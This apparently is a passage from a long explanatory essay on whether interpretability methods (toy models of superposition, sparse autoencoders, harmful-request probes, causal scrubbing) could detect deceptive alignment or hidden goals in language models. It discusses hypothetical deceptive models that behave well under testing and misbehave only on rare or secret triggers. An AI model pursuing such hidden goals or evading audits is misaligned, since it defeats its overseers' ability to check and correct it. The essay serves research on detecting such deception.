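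Explaining one behaviour is also very different from explaining a whole model. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, while GPT-2 small can continue almost any English text. Researchers had also chosen behaviours they expected to be able to explain. Redwood Research called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Starting with easy cases is sensible, but success on them is weak evidence of how often researchers would succeed on behaviours they had not chosen.

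A harder problem is that the researchers already knew what a correct result looked like. They knew the sum, the right name, the city and the position of every disc on the board. This let them design probes, choose what to remove and recognise success. Burns and colleagues searched for a direction without labels, but they used questions with known answers to check whether it worked. An auditor looking for a hidden goal does not know what the goal is, when it affects behaviour, or whether there is one.

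Nearly all of this work is at level 1 of Hubinger's eight levels, explaining parts of a trained model. The studies of induction heads and addition also made a start on level 2 by describing how a mechanism develops in training. Checking a whole model for a hidden optimiser would require level 4, and nobody had a method for that, even for models that were not deceptive.

### What would count as finding a goal

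Even perfect knowledge of what a model believes might not reveal what it is trying to do. An Othello player trying to win and one trying to lose both need to know where the pieces are. Similarly, an honest model and a deceptive one could store the same facts about the Space Needle and have the same internal direction separating true statements from false ones. The 2022 results were about patterns, computations and beliefs, all of which the two models could share.

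If a network stores its goal in an identifiable place, researchers could test for it fairly simply by changing the stored goal and checking whether the agent uses its existing skills to pursue the new one. For example, a CoinRun agent should still jump gaps and dodge monsters, but on its way to the new target. It should also do so in levels that the researchers had not used to find the goal.

But the agent may not store a goal anywhere. It could have learned hundreds of separate habits, such as jumping at the edge of a gap and moving right when the path is clear, that together take it to the end of the level without anything in the network representing "go right". An auditor looking for a stored goal would find nothing, but the agent would still be misaligned by Langosco and colleagues' definition, which depends on the agent's path. Detecting this from the network's internals would require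 understanding how the habits combine, which would be much harder than moving the coin.

Deceptive alignment makes a stored goal somewhat more likely, because a deceptive model must represent its goal in some form, at least while it works out that good behaviour serves that goal. That form could be complicated, spread across many layers or active only in rare situations. Conjecture reported that researchers disagreed about how messy networks are inside. Some expected clear features and circuits, others expected dense correlations that people could never put into words, and most expected something in between. The more a network resembles a mass of correlations, the less reason there is to expect a goal that researchers can isolate.

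The closest attempt to find a goal came a few months after the end of 2022, when *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They concluded that the network had several goals that applied in different contexts.

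Researchers found 11 channels (grids of activations that correspond to positions in the maze) that tracked where the cheese was. By changing activations in these channels, they could often draw the mouse towards a chosen place without retraining the network. A stored goal should pass roughly this test, and the network partly passed it. The control was incomplete, and the information about the cheese was spread redundantly across the channels.

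The result is encouraging because it shows that researchers can locate and change part of a trained agent's goal. It is less encouraging as a model for an audit, because the network was tiny and the researchers could see the cheese and had already watched the mouse go to the wrong place. The circuits they identified were also for the cheese, which was the goal the trainers intended, and not for the corner, which was the goal an auditor would worry about.

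*Trying to Isolate Objectives*, a post from January 2023, proposed studying at a high level what objectives are and how they might appear in a network, in the hope of finding them without first explaining every small circuit. If this worked, it would avoid much of the problem of scale. But it was a research proposal, and it shows that researchers were still working out what to look for.

### What a reader could conclude in December 2022

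These results gave good reason to reject the strongest pessimism about interpretability. Yudkowsky had written in June that people had no idea what was going on inside large networks. By December, researchers could explain some of the workings of small ones, and they had used those explanations to edit facts stored in a model, alter a model's internal representation of a game board, and find sentences that a model would get wrong. Progress was also impressively fast. In 2021, Anthropic's detailed accounts of language models covered only networks with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers.

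A careful reader would still have raised their estimate of the chance of detecting deception only slightly, because most of these results would probably have appeared whether or not detection was achievable. To use invented numbers, a reader might have begun with a 10 per cent chance that interpretability would eventually detect hidden goals reliably. If results this good had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if detection would work, and a 60 per cent chance if it would not, the reader should have moved to about 14 per cent. Finding a planted goal in a small model would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have been far less likely if the methods could explain only familiar behaviours.

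A reader in 2022 could not have known about the later corrections, but some warnings were already visible. Wang and colleagues published the test that their own explanation failed. The weakness in the search for truth followed from its formula, though nobody published the proof until a year later. The claim about where facts are stored was harder to doubt at the time because two different kinds of experiment seemed to agree.

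It would have been reasonable to fund more of this work to find out whether detection was possible, but not to trust a model because one of these methods had found nothing wrong with it. In November 2022 Conjecture listed that mistake among the risks of its own field, warning that inadequate interpretability could give people a false sense of security about powerful systems.

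## Superposition and the plan to list every feature of a network

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model needs some assurance that the search missed nothing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard wanted to be confident that a model would never "deliberately deceive" anyone, and they thought a complete list of its features was a promising way to get there. With such a list, researchers could break a worst-case claim into many small ones by checking it against each feature in turn. They might also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

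A model that represents the world has to represent the unpleasant things in it. A model that can follow the plot of a spy novel, for example, needs some representation of lying. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues write in a footnote that they would rather show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits than show that the list contains no such feature. Those circuits might include the ones that choose what the model tells people about its own plans.

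In large language models, a neuron rarely corresponds to one clear feature, so researchers can't list the features just by going through the neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A language model could easily use the extra room, since it might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. Large models already store facts about so many obscure people that these people probably outnumber the models' neurons.

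Superposition also makes simpler checks unreliable. Suppose researchers collect examples of deception and test whether the activations for a new input point in a similar direction to the activations for those examples. If features overlap, an unrelated feature may make the new activations point that way.

It isn't entirely clear what counts as a feature. If a feature is any function of the input, arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car" count. If it is any property that people understand, the list leaves out properties that a model has discovered and people have not. Elhage and colleagues loosely define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes the features of one network depend on what a larger one would do.

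### A network whose features are known

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When S is high, the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover the original:

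h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W gives each feature a direction in the smaller space, and h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. To read a feature back, the network measures how far h points along that feature's direction, which is the job of Wᵀ, and adds a number called the bias, b. The ReLU function then replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error

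L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over all inputs and features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions gains nothing by storing more than m features, so it keeps the m most important and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. If an active feature pushes the reading of an absent one below zero, the output is still zero, which is correct. A slightly negative bias can remove small positive interference too.

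### Five features in two dimensions

A network can represent five features, A to E, in two dimensions by pointing them 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. If every direction has length 1 and every active feature has a value of 1, an active feature changes another feature's reading by the cosine of the angle between the two. This is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features 144 degrees apart. A bias of −0.309 cancels the interference from one active neighbour. The table shows the resulting readings.

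| Feature | Only A active, before bias | Output | A and C active, before bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| B | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| C | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| D | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| E | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When only A is active, the network outputs only A, though at 0.691 instead of 1. When A and C are both active, the network outputs neither of them and instead outputs B, which is inactive. This happens because the directions of A and C add up to 0.618 times the direction of B. The network would produce the same h if B alone were active at 0.618, so no method that uses only h can distinguish the two cases.

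Trained networks partly correct the low reading by making the directions longer. With directions about 1.2 times as long and a bias of −0.447, A alone reads 1. But when A and C are both active, both still read 0, and the false reading for B rises to 0.447.

These mistakes can survive training because they are rare. In one of the pentagon experiments, each feature was active 5 per cent of the time, so two features 144 degrees apart were the only active ones in about 1.1 per cent of inputs. If each feature were active once in a million inputs, this would happen about five times in a trillion. Someone checking for deception has less reason to ignore rare combinations, because a deceptive model may misbehave only in unusual circumstances.

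### When networks start to overlap features

Whether the network uses superposition depends largely on how sparse the features are. When all five features are always active, the network gives each of the two most important its own dimension and does not store the others. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

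Elhage and colleagues studied the change in the smallest possible case, where a network has two features and one dimension to store them in. The network can keep only the first feature (W = [1, 0]), keep only the second (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). If it stores both, it can represent either one alone but not both at once. As the features' sparsity and relative importance vary, the best arrangement changes abruptly. The researchers call this a phase change, and found it both in trained networks and when they calculated the losses directly.

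With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, more of these regular shapes appeared. The researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets by

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For a feature in the pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4, so five features share two dimensions. The values clustered at such fractions: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

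These shapes become distorted when features differ in importance or tend to occur together. The network tends to put features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. If it doesn't have room for two features that occur together, it may store their sum and discard their difference. The CoinRun agent might therefore have one feature for both the coin and the end wall. An auditor with a perfect list of that agent's features would then find no separate entry for the coin.

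Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network handled more than 20, and every neuron responded to many of them. Researchers who wanted to trace circuits would therefore have to separate overlapping computations as well as overlapping features.

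Superposition made the toy networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. If features overlap, an attacker can change the reading of an important feature by making small changes to many others. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to a tenth of the average size of an input, and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. Training the network against such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks about 80 per cent as large as the input.

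The researchers expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of clear and confusing neurons, and perhaps the link to adversarial examples. They were much less sure about the geometry, parts of which they thought might be peculiar to the toy model. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, later layers have more neurons that respond to unrelated things. This supports the theory, because later layers probably represent rarer properties, such as a floppy ear instead of an edge, and the theory predicts more superposition for rarer properties. The evidence is indirect, however, because nobody could check InceptionV1's features against a known list.

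Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated parts of the toy results. Redwood also found that the boundaries between the phases look quite different with other activation functions. These results are a reason to trust the basic effect but to be careful about its details.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues describe three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could build models without it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model, or combine the two approaches by building models in which those directions are easier to find.

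Superposition is easy to remove from the toy networks. Adding a penalty for large activations to the training objective makes them drop their less important features. The phase change gave Elhage and colleagues some hope that a real model could also be completely free of superposition, but they expected such a model to perform much worse, since superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one. They suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each input, might lose less performance because they have more neurons for the same amount of computing.

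Untangling an ordinary model doesn't harm its performance, but researchers no longer know how many features to expect. In simplified form, a result from compressed sensing limits the number of features per dimension to at most about 1 / (−p ln p), times a constant that depends on the details, where p is how often each feature is active. Elhage and colleagues guess that language models have features for people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens. For p = 1/1,000,000, the formula gives about 72,000 features per dimension. Real models may store far fewer, but the theory allows for an extremely long list.

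The researchers also warned that the calculation might be enormous. It would start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and might have to list a thousand or more times as many features as there are neurons. Anthropic had already tried the combined approach with softmax linear units, and found that making some features clearer can hide others.

Elhage and colleagues thought all three approaches were possible if the model didn't need to be competitive, but very difficult for a modern language model. Readers in 2022 therefore had good reason to take superposition seriously as an obstacle, and very little evidence that anybody could remove it.

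### Sparse autoencoders

Most researchers who followed up the paper tried to untangle ordinary models, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a model's activations x and rewrites them as

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction from a long learned list, fᵢ(x) is how active it is on this input, b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes the error small while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero:

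loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. The method needs no labels, so in principle it can find features that no researcher had in mind.

The pentagon shows why this might go wrong. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the five correct directions and receives an input with A and C active. It can reproduce h exactly with A and C at 1, or with B alone at 0.618. The second reconstruction uses fewer features, so the penalty favours it even though it is wrong. Such exact coincidences should be less common in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

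Conjecture ran the first tests within months. Its *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (late 2022) reported that a very simple autoencoder could recover the known features of artificial data. *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* replicated that result and reported that the method struggled on real models at first, then showed promise on extremely small ones. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a "scalable, unsupervised method" could resolve superposition in language models.

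Anthropic also trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and about 131,000 features, and all were trained on the same layer. The researchers had to choose these numbers themselves because the method does not determine how many features the layer really has.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, training autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the features were easy to interpret, and some responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic increased the activity of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to produce a version of the model known as Golden Gate Claude.

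This was much stronger evidence than anyone had in 2022 that the features of a large model could be found. It did not show that the researchers had found all of them, and the labels were less reliable than the demonstration suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the work but points out that the bridge label fits only the feature's strongest activations, and that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. It raises the concern that such names give a false sense of security.

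### What the lists leave out

The error term ε(x) contains everything in the activations that is not on the list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested how much it matters. They used autoencoders to trace how two language models choose the correct verb after a singular or plural subject, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". In Pythia-70M, the smaller model, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on the task. Explaining half of that performance took about 1,500 ordinary neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000.

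That is a large improvement, and it includes circuits as well as features. But when Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the model's main stream of activations, performance dropped severely. Even for subject-verb agreement, the models were relying heavily on something the autoencoders had not captured. An auditor who wanted to rule out a plan to deceive would have to know what was in those error terms.

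The share of variance an autoencoder explains is the most common measure of how much it misses, but it can be very misleading. Variance is how much activations differ from their average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that in some models a few enormous activations put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can then explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance while missing 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction. For example, if the variance outside that direction is 0.12 per cent of the total, missing a third of it lowers the score by only 0.04 percentage points.

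The same enormous activations make the lists of features unstable. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders more than once on the same model and compared the features that mattered most to its performance. On average, 47 of the top 50 in one run had no match in another. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards fixed much of this. In the affected models, the share of top features that matched rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Some of the failure therefore came from a correctable fault in the method, which a nearly perfect score had hidden.

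The penalty for active features causes other problems. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how it can split a broad concept into many narrow ones. It can also cause feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. Suppose the list has a feature for lying and another for lying about money. Whenever the money feature is active, the general one is redundant, so the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by leaving the general one off. An auditor who watched only the general feature would miss the lies about money. Many features can also be broken down into combinations of more basic ones, which suggests that the autoencoder has not found a unique set of basic parts.

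Researchers have used two kinds of control to test whether the lists contain real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) created artificial data with known features, as Conjecture had done, but found that the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied the method to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual quality scores were broadly similar to those for trained models. A good score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned, although the features from trained and random models may still differ in ways that the scores do not measure.

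### Google DeepMind's practical test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if autoencoders would help with ambitious problems later, they should already make some useful task easier. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of them on one such task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, using 4,046 requests. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

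The researchers expected the autoencoder to do well on these unfamiliar requests. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in the activations, so it might pick up accidental differences between the two kinds of training example. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

The opposite happened. The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 means it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. The best single feature from the autoencoder didn't separate the training examples well. A probe using about 20 of the autoencoder's features was nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

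Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. For the original autoencoder, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. The information lost in the reconstruction mattered mostly on unfamiliar requests, which is worrying for an audit because the auditor wants to know how a model will behave in situations the tests did not cover.

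The comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, because one had also helped the ordinary probe. The researchers had used it to examine their data, and they noticed a feature for question marks, which was there because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences, which improved the results of both methods. Marks and colleagues had used features more directly to deal with an accidental correlation. They trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender always predicted profession, then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant. This made the classifier rely less on gender, without any examples in which gender failed to predict profession.

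A more important limit of the DeepMind result is that the team needed thousands of labelled requests to train the ordinary probe, and an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal would have no such examples. The test shows that autoencoders were a poor way to detect something the researchers could already define, but not whether autoencoders can help an auditor work out what to look for.

Smith and colleagues cautioned against concluding too much from one task, because harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect list of those concepts would not have helped much. But other research had reached similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent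 improvement. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in the data. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary probes beat autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour.

Smith and colleagues suggested that the field had invested too much in autoencoders. They still wanted to use autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour, and thought some of the method's faults might be fixable. They were more pessimistic about the original ambition of finding a model's true concepts. They thought current autoencoders were clearly far from achieving it, and were unsure whether such concepts exist.

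Developers have continued to release autoencoders. Google DeepMind followed its first public collection, Gemma Scope, with Gemma Scope 2. In 2026 the Qwen team released a collection for its Qwen3.5 models, which is cited in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a paper on a new way of training autoencoders. Researchers can now apply the method to modern models without training an autoencoder themselves. How to measure the method's success is less settled, as the title of another 2026 paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, suggests. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the team that ran the probing study, allows that some future version may prove useful, but distinguishes this from believing that the present ones are good.

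### From a list of features to a claim about deception

To rule out deception in the way Elhage and colleagues hoped, researchers would have to show that features exist, list them all, label them correctly, trace the circuits they take part in, and be confident that the result holds in new situations. Some of these steps have much stronger evidence than others.

The best-supported claim is that networks represent many properties as directions. The evidence includes the Othello network's record of the board, the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the ordinary probe's success at detecting harmful intent. It is less certain that everything in a network breaks down this way. A list of features may also have no natural end, since Elhage and colleagues often imagine an infinite number of them, each less important than the one before. Researchers would then have to decide where to stop, and Steiner's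 point about rare mechanisms would apply to whatever they left out.

The plan is weakest on completeness. Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder lists, its error term contains information the model needs, and on artificial data it can miss most of the features. A complete list may still be possible, and the correction by Delisle and Tan shows that the lists can improve, but researchers have no test for whether a real model's list is complete.

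At one minute per feature, a person would need about 280 years of full-time work to label the 34 million features of a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers therefore use another language model to describe each feature from examples of text that activate it, and then test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. Smith and colleagues point out that the average score across features can mislead. An autoencoder could have very many features that each respond to one pair of words, and a few incomprehensible ones that account for nearly all of the model's behaviour. Most of its features would then have excellent labels, but the researchers would still understand very little of the model.

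Even with correct labels, the list would show which concepts a model represents, but not how it combines them into plans. A model could build a deceptive plan out of features that also have innocent uses, such as those for its trainers, rewards and the future. Elhage and colleagues anticipated this by making their claim about circuits. *Sparse Feature Circuits* shows that researchers can trace such circuits for a point of grammar, where they already know the right answer. Nobody has traced every circuit that includes a deception feature and shown that all of them are harmless.

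The claim would also have to hold for inputs that researchers never tried. An autoencoder learns its list of features from a sample of activations, so it can't learn a feature that is never active in that sample. Anthropic used 8 billion data points for its one-layer transformer. A feature that is active once in 100 billion data points would have had about an 8 per cent chance of appearing in that sample. If a model becomes deceptive only when it receives a signal that nobody else knows, the relevant features might not appear in a sample of any practical size.

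These weaknesses matter less for finding deception than for ruling it out. Suppose a hidden goal involves 20 features and an autoencoder has an independent 9 per cent chance of listing each. The chance that it lists at least one is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 per cent, but the chance that it lists all 20 is practically zero. An incomplete list can therefore be useful to an auditor who recognises the right entry, and auditing teams have since used autoencoders in this way. However, the 85 per cent figure is optimistic because it assumes independence. If the goal seldom affects what the model does, all 20 features may be rare, and listing rare features reduces an autoencoder's training loss the least.

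## Causal scrubbing and the completeness of explanations

A partial explanation of a network can be enough to edit a fact or predict a mistake, but it can't rule out deception, because the deception may be in the part it leaves out. To make a worst-case claim, researchers therefore need to know how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for.

In 2022 researchers had no standard way to measure how complete an explanation was. Each team devised its own checks. Olsson and colleagues, for example, offered six lines of evidence about induction heads. To judge a result, a reader had to understand both the network and the explanation well, then decide whether the evidence was enough.

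Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (December 2022) proposed a general test. The researchers wanted something like property-based testing in software, where a tool generates many cases and checks that a program behaves as its author expects. With such a test, larger teams could work on larger models while relying less on individual judgement.

### How the test works

To use causal scrubbing, researchers must first write their explanation as a formal hypothesis with three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph whose steps people can understand, and a mapping from each step in the simpler graph to the part of the network that carries it out. Under the hypothesis, any part of the network with no counterpart in the simpler graph is irrelevant to the behaviour.

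Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is above 3. The network has four internal parts, A, B, C and D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks the second, and D answers yes if either check succeeds, while C and the third number make no difference.

If that is right, A should treat all inputs with a first number above 3 alike, so its activation on one of them should work just as well on another. The algorithm makes every replacement of this kind that the hypothesis allows. One run might go like this:

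1. Take an input to test, such as (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is yes.
2. Work backwards from the output. For D, pick a random input that should give D the same value, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick a random input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, pick one that agrees with it on the second number, such as (2, 3, 6).
4. Feed A the 4 from its new input, but take the other two numbers from somewhere else at random. Treat B in the same way, keeping only its 3. Take C's activation from any input at all.
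5. Let D compute its answer from these activations, and compare it with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is correct, the network will still output yes, because A has received a number above 3. But if A actually checks whether the first number is above 5, the 4 will fail that check and the network will wrongly output no. Over many runs, mistakes like this raise the network's average loss, a measure of its error.

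Causal scrubbing replaces activations with activations from other real inputs, not with zeros or averages. An activation can matter to a network without carrying information about the task, for example because later parts only work when it is within its usual range. Setting it to zero tests whether the network works without that activation, while swapping in its value from another input tests whether the network depends on the information it carries.

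Setting a part's output to zero can also hide the part's importance. Suppose a network normally uses two parts, but has a backup that takes over when the second part's output is zero. A researcher who sets that output to zero will see no change in performance and conclude that the part does nothing. Replacing the output with a misleading value from another input won't trigger the backup, so performance will suffer.

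The score for a hypothesis is

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model)

where L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after all the replacements, and L_baseline is its loss when researchers have removed the information they want to explain. A score of 100 per cent means that the replacements did no harm on average. The score can also be negative or above 100 per cent, so it isn't really a fraction of anything.

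### A network that checks brackets

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads in each layer, that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The researchers had already studied this network and believed that two heads checked whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They believed that a third head checked whether any closing bracket lacks an earlier opening bracket to match it, as in "())(".

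They tested this account of the three heads, then added details about how the heads get their results. For the baseline, they shuffled the correct answers among the strings. The table also includes a network that ignores the brackets and always gives a 26 per cent chance that they balance, the share of balanced strings in the data.

| What the researchers tested | Average loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
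|---|---|---|---|
| The network with no replacements | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Which three heads report the two checks | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how two heads compare the counts | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with details of how the third head checks nesting | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| The account with both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Always giving a 26% chance of balance | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
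| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific, because a more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, each of which can lower the score. A single run testing the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways, either missing some routes for information or slightly misdescribing what the network was computing.

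They had already found one such mistake. In an earlier version of their explanation, two of the heads checked only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. That version scored 88 per cent, and adding the check on the first bracket raised the score to 93. The researchers noted that they could not have inferred from the 88 per cent alone that anything was missing.

The constant guess explains nothing about the network, but it scores 87 per cent, well above the full account's 72. The researchers acknowledged in the comments that they should have included this comparison. They still thought the result meaningful, because the network gives very confident answers even after scrubbing, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. The accuracy figures partly support them, since the full account gets 82 per cent of strings right and the constant guess only 74. But an auditor who saw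 only "72 per cent of loss recovered" would probably have expected a much better explanation.

### Induction heads again

The second test used a small language model with two attention layers of eight heads each. In the standard account, the induction heads in the second layer rely on a first-layer head that records the previous word at each position. Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used a narrower baseline than the bracket experiment. Feeding a different text to only the induction heads raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. An explanation's score measures how much of that 0.053 increase it recovers.

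An attention head computes what to look for, what each earlier position offers, and what to copy. The researchers tested the standard account of each step separately, and it recovered 51, 79 and 90 per cent. Tested together, the three accounts recovered only 35 per cent, close to the product of the separate scores, 36 per cent. Omissions in each part of an explanation can therefore add up to a larger omission in the whole.

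They then revised the account four times:

- Letting the induction heads use the typical output of all the first-layer heads, not just the one that records the previous word, raised the score to 62 per cent.
- Letting them match the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76 per cent.
- Leaving several first-layer heads unscrubbed, including some that look for earlier copies of the current token, raised it to 91 per cent. The researchers were happy with the score but not with how little this version explained.
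- Treating the heads that look for copies as if they always attended to the current token lowered the score to 86 per cent, but made the account more specific.

This was real progress, and the test guided it. The researchers thought that developing such a precise account with ad hoc checks would have been much harder. The results did little to undermine the original work, however. Some of the people who wrote the induction-head paper guessed scores in roughly the right range when the researchers described the first experiment to them.

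An explanation's score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The standard account left the model with a loss of about 0.194 and scored 35 per cent. With a cruder baseline that had a hypothetical loss of 1.0, the same account would have scored 96 per cent. Scores from different experiments are therefore comparable only if their baselines are.

### What Redwood hoped to use it for

Redwood Research listed several uses for causal scrubbing, including detecting deceptive alignment. The most obvious was checking explanations that people had written. This might matter most if developers ran large interpretability projects just before releasing a very powerful model. Software could also search for the explanation with the best score, or AI systems could write explanations and use the score as feedback.

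All of these uses would require people to understand the result. The researchers feared this might be impossible, because much of what happens inside a powerful system may be too complex for any explanation people could follow. Much of their interest came from uses where no human or AI would need to understand the explanation.

They suggested that developers might detect deception this way by comparing a trusted weak model with an untrusted strong one. Software would search for explanations of why the two models take similar actions. The structure of the explanation might then show whether the strong model is deceptively aligned, even if nobody could read its content. Similar methods might help with the Alignment Research Center's problem of getting a model to report what it believes, and might help developers judge arguments that a model will misbehave in situations that random testing is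 unlikely to reach.

This is an interesting answer to Yudkowsky's worry that a model's thoughts would be too alien to translate, because it doesn't require translating them. But it was only a sketch of a method, and it relies on software finding accurate explanations of large models. In 2022, skilled researchers working by hand had not produced a fully accurate explanation even of a network that checks whether brackets are balanced.

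### How a false explanation can pass

The researchers acknowledged that causal scrubbing handles continuously varying quantities badly, because it replaces an activation only with one that is exactly equivalent under the hypothesis. They also noted that it can be slow, because it visits a part of the network once for every path from that part to the output. An explanation with ten layers of ten fully connected parts has 10 billion such paths.

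Causal scrubbing can also give a high score to a false or incomplete explanation. Suppose a model has a rule of thumb that adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, a second mechanism that adds 2 more, and a third that counteracts the rule of thumb by subtracting 2. The total is 10. An explanation that includes only the rule of thumb also predicts 10, so it would look complete despite leaving out the other two mechanisms. The third mechanism may be important on other data, where the rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues had found attention heads of this kind in GPT-2 small, which lowered the score of the right name.

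In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial programs whose workings they knew. The method correctly identified true hypotheses and gave a useful measure of how wrong others were. But it also accepted some hypotheses that would have produced different outputs from the real program, because the replacements improved performance on some inputs and worsened it on others, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

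Looking at each input separately would prevent much of this. Redwood Research used averages because a network's behaviour includes random noise that nobody needs to explain. A reader of the pitfalls post replied that what looks like noise on one set of data might matter on another. A leftover mechanism with no average effect in testing could determine how the model behaves once the inputs change. For someone looking for hidden goals, this concern seems more important than the convenience of ignoring noise.

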